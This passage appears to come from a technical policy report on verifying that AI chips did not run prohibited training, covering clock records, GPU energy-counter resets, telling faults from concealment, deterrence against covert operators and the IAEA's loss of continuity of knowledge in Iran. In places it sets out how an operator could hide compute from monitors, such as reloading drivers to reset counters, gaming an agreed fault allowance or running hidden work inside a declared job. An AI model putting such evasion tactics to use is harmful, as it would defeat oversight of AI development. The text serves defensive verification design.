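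On 20 November 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to take direct control of the CAT. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the proposal would carry over the clock requirements and extend some of them to the exchanges and FINRA. Firms would have to keep records of what they report for at least three years. The existing duties stay in force while the proposal is pending.

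### What would carry over to AI chips

A no-run verifier mainly needs to know how long a chip went unobserved, so it could do without the microsecond accuracy that market regulators need to put individual orders in sequence. A limit of one second, the loosest in either set of rules, would be enough for the edge calculation above.

Requiring a common time reference is more useful. A data centre that kept its records in local time would repeat an hour of timestamps every autumn wherever the clocks go back, and its records would be hard to match with those from another country. FINRA's definition of the tolerance should also suit compute monitoring, because it limits the total error, with no separate allowance for delay or drift. If data centres had the European duty to identify where the system applies the timestamp, the verifier would know whether the chip or the collector adds it.

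The most valuable duty is logging clock checks, including failed ones, because the log lets the verifier put an upper bound on how long a clock may have been wrong. The operator should keep the log at least as long as the readings. In the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the log can outlast the data, since the SEC (2026) approved a change in March that lets the exchanges and FINRA delete CAT data more than three years old. A yearly review like the European one would be too infrequent on its own, because a whole ninety-day window could pass between reviews.

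Financial regulators also distinguish an occasional clock fault from misconduct. Under FINRA's *6865. Time Stamp and Clock Synchronization Rule Violations* (2017), a firm may be in breach if it shows a pattern of unsynchronised timestamps without reasonable justification or exceptional circumstances. In the EU, a venue whose clocks don't meet the required standard may temporarily lose its share of the revenue from combined data for shares and exchange-traded funds, although the data provider can make an exception for unavoidable events. A no-run scheme could likewise excuse the operator for an unavoidable fault, but it would still have to count the affected hours as unobserved.

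Self-certification is the hardest part to transfer. Brokers check their own clocks and keep their own logs, under a regulator that can punish them. A national AI regulator could do the same with domestic companies. Between rival states, the verifier would have to check the clocks itself, for example by sending each chip a nonce every hour and comparing the time in the reply with its own clock. If 10,000 chips failed a check, and the verifier had no other way to date their records, it would have to add 3.6 × 10^22 operations to the ceiling to cover the hour since the last successful check.

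## Counter resets

A counter may reset to zero between readings, so its running total can mislead the verifier even when the record is complete, signed and correctly dated.

Monitoring software distinguishes counters, which are running totals, such as the energy a chip has used, from gauges, which are current measurements, such as the power it is drawing. *OpenMetrics 2.0* (Silva Sens, Płotka and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for publishing such readings, allows a gauge to rise or fall freely but a counter to fall only when it resets to zero.

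A gauge contains no information about the time between readings. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that Nvidia GPUs produce a new power value only about ten times a second, so a collector that fetches one every 30 seconds keeps about one value in 300. If the collector then fails for six hours, the power readings for those hours are lost. With a running energy total, the next reading still includes everything the chip used in the meantime. OpenTelemetry's *Metrics Data Model*, the specification for a widely used set of monitoring tools, also allows "delta" reporting, in which each message contains only the increase since the last one. Delta reporting would suit a certificate badly, because if a message is lost, so is the increase it contained.

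### What sends a total back to zero

Nvidia's documentation for *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption*, the function that returns a GPU's energy total, defines the total as the millijoules consumed since the driver was last reloaded. The driver is the software the server uses to control the GPU. The documentation mentions no other cause of a reset, but a reboot must also reset the total, because the server reloads the driver when it starts.

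Joule Profiler, a tool built on the same function, describes the total as running since the driver loaded "or the counter was reset", so there may also be a way to reset the counter directly. An operator hardly needs one, since an administrator can usually restart the total at will by reloading the driver.

Replacing a broken chip also starts a new total. If the archive files readings by slot instead of by serial number, the replacement looks like a reset, and the energy the old chip used after its last reading goes unrecorded. If the archive files two chips under one name and their readings alternate, with one total at 50 megajoules (MJ) and the other at 3, it shows a reset at every second reading although none happened. OpenTelemetry treats combining two chips' readings like this as an error and requires a single source for each series.

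A counter overflows when it passes the largest number it can hold and starts again from zero. At 700 watts, Nvidia's 64-bit total, which counts energy in millijoules, would take about 835,000 years to overflow. But if any program between the chip and the archive stored that total in 32 bits, it would overflow every 1.7 hours at the same power.

A zero can also mean that there is no counter. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of training costs, found the energy total on data-centre GPUs but not on the Ampere-generation cards available to the researchers. Their software records how it obtained each energy figure and never accepts a zero as a measurement. A verifier should probably adopt both rules.

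### The usual repair gives a minimum

Prometheus, the monitoring software that GWDG uses, handles resets automatically. According to Prometheus' *Query functions*, the software treats any fall between two consecutive readings as a reset. *How Exactly Does PromQL Calculate Rates?* (Volz, 2021) explains that it then assumes the counter restarted from zero and adds the last reading before the fall to the readings after it. Readings of 48, 50, 3 and 5 MJ become 48, 50, 53 and 55 MJ, an increase of 7 MJ.

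Volz points out that anything the counter added between the last reading and the reset is lost, so the chip used at least 7 MJ and perhaps more. That minimum is enough for an engineer watching a graph, but a no-run certificate needs the maximum that the chip could have used.

When readings are frequent, the minimum and maximum are close together. With a reading every 30 seconds, a reset leaves at most 30 seconds in doubt. Even if each of 10,000 chips reset once a day for ninety days, the resets would add only 2.7 × 10^22 operations to the capacity ceiling, or 0.3% of the EU threshold. Resets add much more uncertainty during a long collector outage.

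Summing chips' energy counters before checking for resets can hide the resets, and the Prometheus documentation warns against it. Suppose one chip's counter in an eight-chip server resets from 50 MJ to 3 MJ, while the other seven counters each rise by 10 MJ. The total rises by 23 MJ, so the reset isn't visible, although the chips used at least 73 MJ.

A verifier should calculate increases by subtracting the raw readings itself instead of using Prometheus's `increase()` function. That function extrapolates to the edges of the chosen period, so its result is an estimate, not an upper or lower bound. It also omits any series with fewer than two readings in that period, so a chip that reported only once would be missing from the results.

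### A six-hour gap on one chip

Suppose a GPU can draw no more than 700 watts, and the collector fails for six hours. The most energy it can use in that time is

*700 watts × 21,600 seconds = 15.1 MJ*

If the total was 50 MJ before the gap and is 3 MJ after it, the reset is obvious. The chip has used at least 3 MJ, all of it since the reset. But it may also have run at full power from the start of the gap until the reset, so the verifier has to allow for up to 15.1 MJ.

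A counter can reset between two readings even if the second is higher. If the readings are 2 and 3 MJ, subtraction gives a use of 1 MJ, but the total could have climbed from 2 to 12, reset, and climbed again to 3, which would mean the chip used 13 MJ. Prometheus would not detect this reset, because the later reading is higher than the earlier one. With an unseen reset, the chip could again have used up to 15.1 MJ.

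The verifier in this example has another clue, because 1 MJ in six hours averages 46 watts, which is very low for a large GPU that is switched on. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured 63 watts on an idle A100, an older and smaller chip, before any program had started. At that rate the GPU would use 1.4 MJ in six hours just by staying on, so a rise of 1 MJ suggests a reset, although a rise from 2 to 5 MJ would not.

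A signed start time, recording when the current total began, would settle most of these cases. If both readings have the same start time, there was no reset. If the later reading has a new one, the verifier can calculate the maximum as

*later total + power limit × time from the earlier reading to the new start*

A signed count of resets also shows whether a reset happened, but not when.

| Total before and after | Other signed evidence | Least energy used | Most energy used |
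|---|---|---|---|
| 50 → 3 MJ | None | 3 MJ | 15.1 MJ |
| 50 → 3 MJ | New start, two hours before the later reading | 3 MJ | 13.1 MJ |
| 2 → 3 MJ | None | 1 MJ | 15.1 MJ |
| 2 → 3 MJ | Same start time or same reset count | 1 MJ | 1 MJ |
| 2 → 3 MJ | Reset count one higher | 3 MJ | 15.1 MJ |

The chip, or a trusted component beside it, has to sign the start time or count together with the total. Otherwise the operator could reload the driver and attach the old start time to the new total. A start time is also reliable only if the clock is, so a cautious design would include both the start time and the count.

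### Start times in existing software

Monitoring standards already include start times. In OpenTelemetry's model, readings of a cumulative total that share a start time form an unbroken sequence. If a new sequence has a known start, its first value counts in full. If the start is unknown, the first value adds nothing to the calculated use, because an earlier sequence may already have reported it. For the fall from 50 to 3 MJ, the first rule gives 3 MJ and the second gives zero. Neither figure is a maximum for the energy used. OpenTelemetry still marks this part of the specification as in development.

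OpenMetrics 2.0 recommends a start time for every counter, partly because a start time can reveal a reset even when the counter's value hasn't fallen. Three years earlier, Prometheus developers accepted a plan to support start times, in Silva Sens, Płotka and colleagues' *Prometheus Support for Counter "created" Timestamp* (2023). But Prometheus' *Feature flags* lists both storing start times and using them in calculations as experimental features that are off by default.

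The source also has to provide a start time, but Nvidia's function returns only a number. OpenTelemetry's *Metric Start Time Processor* says that readings collected through its Prometheus receiver usually arrive without a start time. OpenTelemetry's *Prometheus and OpenMetrics Compatibility* calls for leaving the field empty in that case, which at least makes the omission obvious.

Prometheus can also create start times by detecting falls in the total. These start times are convenient for graphs, but they don't help a verifier with the rise from 2 to 3, because Prometheus had no fall to detect.

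### What an intact total can rule out

If a signed start time or reset count shows that the energy total was not reset during an outage, the verifier can sometimes lower the capacity ceiling a great deal. Suppose an A100's total rises by 2 MJ over six hours without readings. Based on Kimpson and colleagues' lowest idle measurement, at least 1.36 MJ of that kept the chip switched on. Their lowest figure for the energy of one operation is 0.51 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros. The remaining 0.64 MJ could power at most 1.3 × 10^18 operations. At its 8-bit peak the chip could have done 1.3 × 10^19, so the energy total lowers the ceiling by about nine-tenths.

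This works best for a chip that was nearly idle. Once average power reaches about 380 watts, the A100 has enough energy to run at its 8-bit peak throughout, so the energy total no longer lowers the ceiling. The 0.51 figure might not be the true minimum, because Kimpson and colleagues couldn't control the chip's clock speed, and a slower clock with a lower voltage might use less energy per operation.

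Energy use is a poor measure of computation because the energy per operation varies so much. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests of matrix multiplication alone, it ranged from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on data chosen to raise energy use. Three megajoules could therefore power anywhere from 1.5 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 operations. Most of this 25-fold range comes from the number format, which alone changes the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, while the values in the data change it by a factor of about 1.9.

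Permitted work makes the problem worse. If the operator declares a job, the verifier has to allow for its having been an expensive version of that job. If it was really a cheap version, the difference in energy could have paid for something else:

*hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the declared job's energy + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation*

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared job leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the worst case for a verifier that has a perfect power record and has confirmed the number format of the declared work. The declared job uses 42% of the A100's 16-bit capacity, and hidden 8-bit work runs at twice the 16-bit speed in the other 58% of the time. The hidden work then amounts to 1.16 times what the chip could have done in 16-bit arithmetic over the whole period.

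That limit is theoretical and assumes that several things go as well as possible for the operator at once. In their experiments, the hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity while the total energy matched that of an honest run. Extra checks and assumptions lower the theoretical limit to 0.059. One assumption is that the verifier can observe the chip's clock speed, which Kimpson and colleagues say no verifier can do today.

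Even an exact count of operations wouldn't distinguish training from inference. A chip that averaged 500 watts for six hours may have been training a model or answering users' queries. A single total for those six hours omits the pattern over time that helps to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses cumulative energy, but combines it with other signals.

### How accurate the readings are

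All of these calculations assume that the counter is accurate, and the evidence on that is mixed. The basic study, *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), compared the built-in power sensors on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs with an external meter. According to a summary in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026), the sensor on recent models samples only about 25% of the running time, which leads to under-reported energy. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) reports that accounting for the unsampled time on the A100 and H100 can change the measured energy by 35% on average and by up to 65%.

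A reading that is too low is the dangerous kind of error for a certificate, because it understates how much the chip could have computed. If the A100 in the earlier example used 3 MJ while its recorded total rose by only 2 MJ, the most it could have computed rises from 9% of its 8-bit peak to 24%.

Researchers disagree about whether the energy total has the same weakness as the power reading. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* calls the total exact for its purpose because the hardware sums it. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) also prefers the total, since the power reading is a one-second average that blurs short events. But *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* considers simple use of the total unreliable because of the sampling problem. This more cautious view seems right for a verifier, because a counter can't include energy that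 its sensor didn't measure.

Two users on Nvidia's forum reported a related problem in *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*. One user's idle RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, had a power reading of 32 watts, which implied 160 joules every five seconds, but the energy total rose by only 70 to 100 joules. These reports are unconfirmed and cover one type of card, and the error could have been in the power reading instead. They are still worrying because an intact energy total is most useful when a chip is nearly idle.

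Newer checks are small. Rahman and Tajdari compared reported power with a smart plug for 49 workloads, all on one desktop computer with an RTX 5080. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) checked built-in readings against wall power on two devices. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their energy measurements on three more A100s and got results within 2–3% of each other. This shows that A100s behave alike, but it would not reveal an error common to all of them.

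Kimpson and colleagues also report that Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for the energy total on the A100. They use the ±5% tolerance that Nvidia documents for power readings on much older GPU generations. A certificate would need stronger evidence of accuracy, such as tests of a random sample of the monitored chips against a trusted external meter, covering both idle and busy periods.

### Counters that survive a power cut

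An energy total that survived driver reloads and power cuts would avoid most of these difficulties. The verifier could subtract the reading at the start of the window from the reading at the end, however often the chip had restarted in between. A server's TPM already has a clock and a reset count that survive restarts, but neither measures energy.

The counter would have to save its total in memory that keeps its contents without power, and this memory wears out as it is rewritten. If each location tolerates 100,000 writes, a common rating, saving once a minute would wear out one location in 69 days, less than a ninety-day window. Spreading the writes over 100 locations would extend that to 19 years. The extra memory and the protection it needs would add some cost to every chip.

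A power cut between saves would still lose up to a minute of energy use, or 0.042 MJ at 700 watts. A designer could avoid undercounting by saving a value slightly higher than the current total and resuming from that value after a power cut. The total would then be a little too high after each interruption, which is safer for a certificate than a total that is too low.

Someone may still be able to clear a persistent counter. If a TPM's reset count is 14, for example, an operator with permission to clear the TPM could do so and then restart the server 14 times to bring the count back to 14. The count alone would not reveal this. A persistent energy total would need either no clearing command or a separate record of clearings that the operator can't erase.

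A persistent counter also doesn't correct a faulty sensor or show what the chip was computing. A persistent count of operations would be more useful than one of energy, because the certificate's limit is a number of operations. But that would require tamper-resistant counting on the chip, which Ansari expects to need years of further development.

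## Telling a fault from concealment

A chip's energy total resets to zero when its driver crashes, and also when an administrator deliberately reloads the driver. Most of the failures described so far can likewise be accidental or deliberate. The cause doesn't change the capacity ceiling, but the verifier needs to know it before accusing the operator of concealment.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calls the difficulty of telling a fault from concealment the attribution problem. The working draft, which MIRI published in June, proposes a system for rival states. Devices on a data centre's network cables hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to isolated computers inside the data centre, which re-run the work and compare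 results.

If the results differ, the operator may have run something it didn't declare. But a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya warns that the check deters less if the operator can always blame a malfunction, and that false accusations will quickly destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every bug as a violation.

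Cankaya's design counts a check as failed outright if the operator can't produce the data or the data doesn't match the hash. If a re-run gives a different output, that needs investigating, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. An investigation is also needed if the two sides' checking computers get different results, and the faulty machine could be the verifier's.

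### The covert adversary

Cankaya, like Shavit, treats the operator as a covert adversary, who weighs the gain from cheating against the risk of exposure. Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed this idea in cryptography, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. They studied parties who compute a joint result from private data without showing each other the data. Earlier methods assumed either that everyone follows the rules or that a cheat will do anything, and protection against a cheat who will do anything was slow. They think the covert adversary describes many companies and governments, for which exposure would be too embarrassing.

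Aumann and Lindell's definition uses a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor, ε. If a strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch the cheat with probability at least ε × p. In one of their methods, one party prepares ten scrambled copies of a program and the other opens nine at random to check them. If the first party tampers with one copy, it is caught unless that copy is the one left unopened, so ε is 9/10.

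Cankaya summarises the logic of deterrence as an inequality:

*probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating*

Suppose the operator would gain 10 from cheating and the penalty is 100. A 50% chance of detection makes the expected penalty 50, which is enough to deter cheating. The verifier also needs to check only a random sample of the work. By Cankaya's figures, if 1% of the work breaks the rules, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

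Aumann and Lindell also require their protocols to be "detection accurate", meaning that they almost never accuse an honest party. Otherwise, they warn, a party caught cheating can claim that the protocol malfunctioned. The method with ten copies meets this condition because an honest party's copies are all correct. The condition is much harder to meet in a data centre, and monitoring records don't meet it because honest operators lose readings too.

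### What false alarms do to deterrence

Two readers made a similar objection in the discussion below Cankaya's draft, about "inspector agents", AI programs that would judge whether a piece of work was permitted. If these programs often flag innocent work, a cheating operator can persuade the verifier to ignore the flags. One of the readers added that the false-alarm rate limits what any investigation can establish, whoever runs it.

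Suppose each of 300 checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm. An honest operator then has a 95% chance of at least one alarm (1 − 0.99^300). That is also the chance of catching an operator that breaks the rules in 1% of its work.

Punishing every alarm doesn't restore the deterrent, because what matters is how much cheating adds to the operator's risk:

*(chance of punishment if cheating − chance if honest) × penalty > gain from cheating*

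With the false alarms above, an honest operator has a 95% chance of punishment. If cheating carries a separate 50% chance of detection, it raises the chance of punishment to 97.5%. Cheating therefore adds only 2.5 to the expected penalty, for a gain of 10. Excusing most alarms also fails to deter cheating. If the operator can pass off 85% of real detections as malfunctions, its chance of punishment for cheating falls from 50% to 7.5%, and the expected penalty of 7.5 is still less than the gain.

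Cankaya didn't directly answer the point about false alarms in the discussion, though the draft calls for inspection software with a low false-positive rate. Cankaya came closest to answering it in an exchange about re-running work. One of the two readers had argued that exact re-runs would require every part of the software to behave identically each time. Cankaya replied that inference usually does so under fixed conditions, and the reader accepted this for inference but not for training. If honest inference always reproduces exactly, a mismatch is strong evidence that something is wrong. That makes re-run checks more reliable but doesn't help explain a missing power reading.

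### Nine hundred faults in a window

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers, and each has a 0.1% chance per day of a fault that interrupts its monitoring. The data centre would average ten faults a day, or about 900 in a ninety-day window. The rate is invented, but the total is close to the earlier estimate of 860 single-server failures for 100,000 chips.

If each fault took an inspector two days to investigate, the verifier would need 20 inspectors working every day of the window to investigate all 900. If it could examine only 30, chosen at random, and three of the 900 covered up forbidden work, it would have about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the three. The total number of faults wouldn't reveal them either, because it would typically vary by about 30 from one window to the next by chance alone.

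Detectors that look for training also raise false alarms. Kimpson's monitor examines a chip's supply current in five-second stretches and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches look wrong. In 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip, it raised one false alarm, while the chip was idle. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but even a rate forty times lower would produce nearly 700 a day.

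### Whether the gaps cluster

A verifier that can't investigate every fault can still look for patterns. Suppose a site has 30 monitoring outages in a window, and 15 of them fall in the hours when it draws the most power. These hours make up 20% of the time, so if outages struck at random, about six would fall in them. The binomial formula gives the chance of 15 or more:

*P(15 or more) = sum from k = 15 to 30 of C(30, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(30 − k) ≈ 0.00023*

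Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k outages from 30. Chance alone would produce a cluster this strong about twice in 10,000 trials.

Monitoring outages that coincide with heavy computation could point to either concealment or a fault. An operator hiding a training run would want the outages to happen then, but heavy load can also cause crashes. Chips run hotter, power supplies work closer to their limits, and a busy server may leave its monitoring program too little processor time. The pattern therefore rules out only one innocent explanation, that outages happen at random regardless of load.

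| Outage risk per hour under heavy load | Expected outages in high-power hours | Chance of 15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at other times | 6 | 0.02% |
| Twice as high | 10 | 4.3% |
| Four times as high | 15 | 57% |

If heavy load makes a monitoring outage four times as likely, an honest operator should expect outages to cluster in hours of heavy load. The verifier can check for this effect in faults that left the monitoring intact. If ordinary jobs also crash four times as often in those hours, load is probably enough to explain the outages.

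The calculation also treats the outages as separate events. If a single failed network switch caused ten of the 15, the site had 21 incidents, six of them in high-power hours. Chance would produce six or more about 23% of the time. The verifier also has to identify the high-power hours without the lost readings, perhaps from the building's own meter.

A verifier should also choose its test before looking at the data. If it tried 20 equally unlikely patterns (such as nights, weekends or one particular building) at each of 200 sites, it would run 4,000 tests and should expect about one result this extreme by chance.

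Even a real pattern doesn't show which outages are suspicious. Aumann and Lindell make a related point about a cheat who makes a coin come up 1 twice as often as 0. Any single 1 is poor evidence of cheating, because a fair coin also produces many 1s. In the example above, the high-power hours have nine more outages than expected, but the test can't show which nine. Clustering therefore raises the likelihood ratio from the earlier discussion of gaps by an amount that depends on how load affects honest machines. This is a good reason to question the operator but doesn't justify an accusation.

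### An agreed fault allowance

The two sides can avoid arguing over every fault by agreeing in advance how many to expect. Cankaya proposes a budgeted rate of faults, partly to protect the operator from the verifier. In that design, the verifier's own equipment handles the operator's secrets, and a rigged device could leak one bit through each deliberate failure.

If the two sides expect 900 monitoring outages per window, they might set the limit at 990. An honest operator would exceed that only once or twice in a thousand windows if the outages were independent. Real outages often come in batches, so the limit would probably have to be higher.

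The number of faults is still a poor measure of how much monitoring the verifier has lost, because a five-minute fault on one server counts the same as a day-long failure of the collector for the whole site. The allowance should therefore limit the total chip-hours of monitoring lost and the number of chips that stop reporting at the same time, as well as the number of faults.

The verifier has to count the computation that could have happened during a fault toward the ceiling, even if the allowance excuses the fault. The 900 faults might all be routine, but if each stopped an eight-chip server from reporting for a day, the chips could have performed up to 6.2 × 10^23 operations in total. If the verifier left those operations out, the allowance would let the operator do that much computation unobserved.

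One reader of Cankaya's draft worried that the operator would control the fault budget and could game it. The draft has both sides agree on the budget, but the operator could still game it if the expected fault rate comes from its own figures, since it gains from a generous limit. The verifier could instead measure the rate on similar equipment that the operator doesn't control. Cankaya already calls for testing before deployment to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

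The allowance also needn't excuse every consequence of a crash. Under Aumann and Lindell's basic definition, stopping halfway through a protocol may count as cheating, even though honest computers crash. They defend this on the grounds that each party can save its data and incoming messages to disk, restart and carry on. They write that it would be "highly suspicious" if a crash also destroyed the disk at the critical moment. They offer a milder definition in which an honest crash never counts as cheating, but warn that it may be impractical to achieve.

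Local storage for monitoring records is cheap, so an agreement could likewise excuse a network outage but require the operator to deliver the stored records afterwards. Failing to keep them would break that duty, but it wouldn't prove that anyone trained a model. Cheap storage is also the best defence of Cankaya's strict rule on missing data, since a failed disk is a weak excuse if the operator could easily have kept a second copy.

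### A graded response

Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on escalating levels of disclosure and investigation, but leaves the details out of the draft because they are partly political. Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification to partial penalties. Neither paper fully specifies who decides at each stage. The table shows one workable arrangement between two states.

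| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recheck | Software repeats the check and requests any late records | Nobody, because the rules are fixed in advance |
| Log disclosure | The operator explains the fault and provides repair and error logs for the affected machines | A joint technical commission |
| Inspection | Inspectors examine the machines, take more samples and interview staff | The commission, at the verifier's request |
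| Pause | The operator switches off some or all of the chips during the investigation | Senior officials, under emergency terms in the agreement |
| Penalty | The other parties impose an agreed cost | Governments |

Within one country, a regulator could run the first three stages, with a court to hear appeals against a pause or a penalty.

The automatic recheck should remove most of the random errors, and Baker and colleagues suggest repeating any computation with a large discrepancy. They cite two studies of random memory errors, which cosmic rays can cause. One found up to one error per billion device-hours, and the other up to thirty. At the higher rate, 10,000 devices would average fewer than one error in ninety days, although one AI chip may contain several memory devices. An operator that blamed cosmic rays for fifty mismatches would be hard to believe, especially if the mismatches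 recurred when the computations were repeated.

Suppose the recheck resolves 95% of the 900 faults and the logs explain 80% of the rest. (Both proportions are invented.) The commission would then review 45 faults, about one every two days, and inspectors would have to look into the nine that the logs don't explain.

Baker and colleagues report that studies of arms control found permanent consultative commissions useful for this sort of work. They quote one study that describes the commission's purpose as preserving the agreement and dealing promptly with misunderstandings and technical violations. An engineer can admit to a badly configured collector more easily before such a commission than before a tribunal.

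An inspection is more intrusive. The verifier can sample the suspect chips more often, and the two sides can let more people see the operator's declarations, starting with the operator's employees. Giving the verifier's staff direct access to the code would come last, because it would expose secrets the system is supposed to protect. These investigations are also costly and inconvenient, which gives the operator a reason to keep its monitoring in good order.

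If the operator refuses to cooperate, the verifier can no longer treat the problem as a technical fault. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat the refusal as a procedural violation, or presume that it indicates an actual breach of the agreement, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. For a no-run scheme, alleging the procedural violation first seems safer, because the verifier can prove that the operator refused an inspection without proving what the chips did.

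If other governments or a court decide the penalty, the verifier needs to be able to prove the cheating to them. *Calling Out Cheaters* notes that in the basic covert-adversary model, an honest party may detect cheating but be unable to convince a third party, such as a judge. It proposes a method that gives the honest party a certificate of the cheating to publish, which nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. It is harder to prove who is at fault for missing records, since the operator may say that it sent them and the verifier lost them. Cankaya's design reduces this problem by splitting the outgoing signal, so both sides receive and store the same hashes.

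A precautionary pause gives the verifier strong assurance that any violation on the declared chips has stopped, but it is expensive. Pausing 10,000 chips would cost about $480,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use for an H100 in another calculation. They reserve such pauses for extreme cases.

They also suggest imposing only part of a penalty, or imposing it with some probability, so that an operator can't build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones. This would help against an operator that stayed just below the standard of proof each time, but it would sometimes punish an honest one for bad luck, which weakens deterrence, as described above. A penalty for something the verifier can prove, such as failing to keep records, would be fairer and would probably deter better.

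Some investigations will probably be unable to determine whether a failure was technical error or malice, though Cankaya hopes that all of them will. A chip may be too badly damaged to examine, or the logs may be consistent with both. Other evidence may settle some of these cases later, but the procedure needs a way to close the rest as unexplained. When a case is closed this way, the operator avoids a penalty, but the affected chip-time is still included in the ceiling.

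## Whether later evidence can close a gap

Even if investigators can't explain why records are missing, other records may show what the chips were doing. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert declared nuclear material, such as enriched uranium, to weapons. Inspectors can't weigh every container every day, so they measure the contents once, then seal the container or keep a camera on it. This lets them rely on the measurement months later. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record that makes this possible. Blair, Baldwin and colleagues (2012), in *A New Look at Continuity of Knowledge*, call it one of the agency's fundamental measures.

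To decide whether continuity has survived, inspectors must examine the seal, the way it is attached, and the container, as the IAEA's safeguards glossary requires. Someone could cut a hole in the back of the container and leave the seal intact. Some seals are electronic and log every opening. Other equipment sends regular data about its own condition, so inspectors learn of a failure early. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* (2014) describes the resulting confidence as depending on the time since the last measurement, the authentication of the data, what inspectors know about possible equipment failures, and the number and type of data collections.

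A broken seal doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has removed material. The IAEA's final remedy is to measure the material again.

### Iran since 2021

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA also lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2022 Iran ordered the removal of monitoring cameras. In its June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, the IAEA concedes that it can't provide any information on how many centrifuges Iran now has.

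Inspectors still visited Iran's declared nuclear sites almost daily until Israel attacked several of them on 13 June 2025. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. The agency estimates that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. It had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and it also based the total on Iran's own information and the plants' past operating records.

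Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. A deal in September let inspectors into some undamaged sites. On 12 November the IAEA told its members that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the declared material at sites affected by the war, according to AP's *UN watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025). Iran ended the deal on 20 November, and new American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026. By June the agency was calling its checks on the enriched uranium "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice", as quoted in Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?*.

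As of the latest IAEA report, dated 13 November 2026, inspectors still can't verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other key site. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA now wants inspectors to return gradually.

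*UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, in The Times of Israel, quotes the IAEA report's central finding that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. For compute monitoring, the equivalent verdict is "undecided". Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published a translation of the report, correctly points out that this doesn't prove Iran has diverted anything towards a weapon, but the IAEA still calls its lack of information a serious proliferation concern.

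Evidence from outside the sites has helped only a little. In February 2026 the IAEA noticed regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The images were a good reason to ask for an inspection, but they couldn't show what the vehicles carried. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, described a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still where it had been before the war, but nobody has been able to check.

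### What inspectors can measure again

Uranium is still there after a gap in monitoring, so inspectors can measure it later. If Iran opened the sites tomorrow and inspectors found 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, most of the doubt about that stockpile would disappear, even though nobody had monitored it for more than a year.

The centrifuges are a harder case. Inspectors haven't been able to see the workshops for more than five years, so counting the machines Iran showed them wouldn't reveal how many others it had made and stored elsewhere.

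After an outage in compute monitoring, the verifier can count 10,000 chips and find every one in its rack, but the count doesn't show what they did during the outage. Nuclear inspectors can wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that sometimes reveal past activity, whereas computation leaves no such particles. A chip's main working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the verifier has to rely on logs, energy records and stored models, many of which the operator can delete.

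Other records are therefore most useful if they were already being made when the main one failed. Similarly, the IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures together where nuclear material is difficult to measure again. Past chip-time is impossible to measure again, so a no-run scheme has a stronger reason to do the same.

### Facility power and network traffic

Suppose 10,000 chips go without readings for a day, in which they could perform at most 8.6 × 10^23 operations. Each chip draws 100 watts when idle and 700 watts at full speed, so together they draw between 1 and 7 megawatts. A trusted meter on their power supply shows 1.2 megawatts all day.

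The extra 0.2 megawatts could run about 333 chips at full speed, so the ceiling falls to 2.9 × 10^22 operations, about a thirtieth of what it was. This assumes that chips do no more work per joule at lower speeds. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't rule out that they do more, so a careful verifier would add a margin. If the meter shows zero and seals show that nobody moved the chips, the ceiling is zero.

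A reading of 6 megawatts would be much less useful. It would show that the chips were busy, but not what they were doing.

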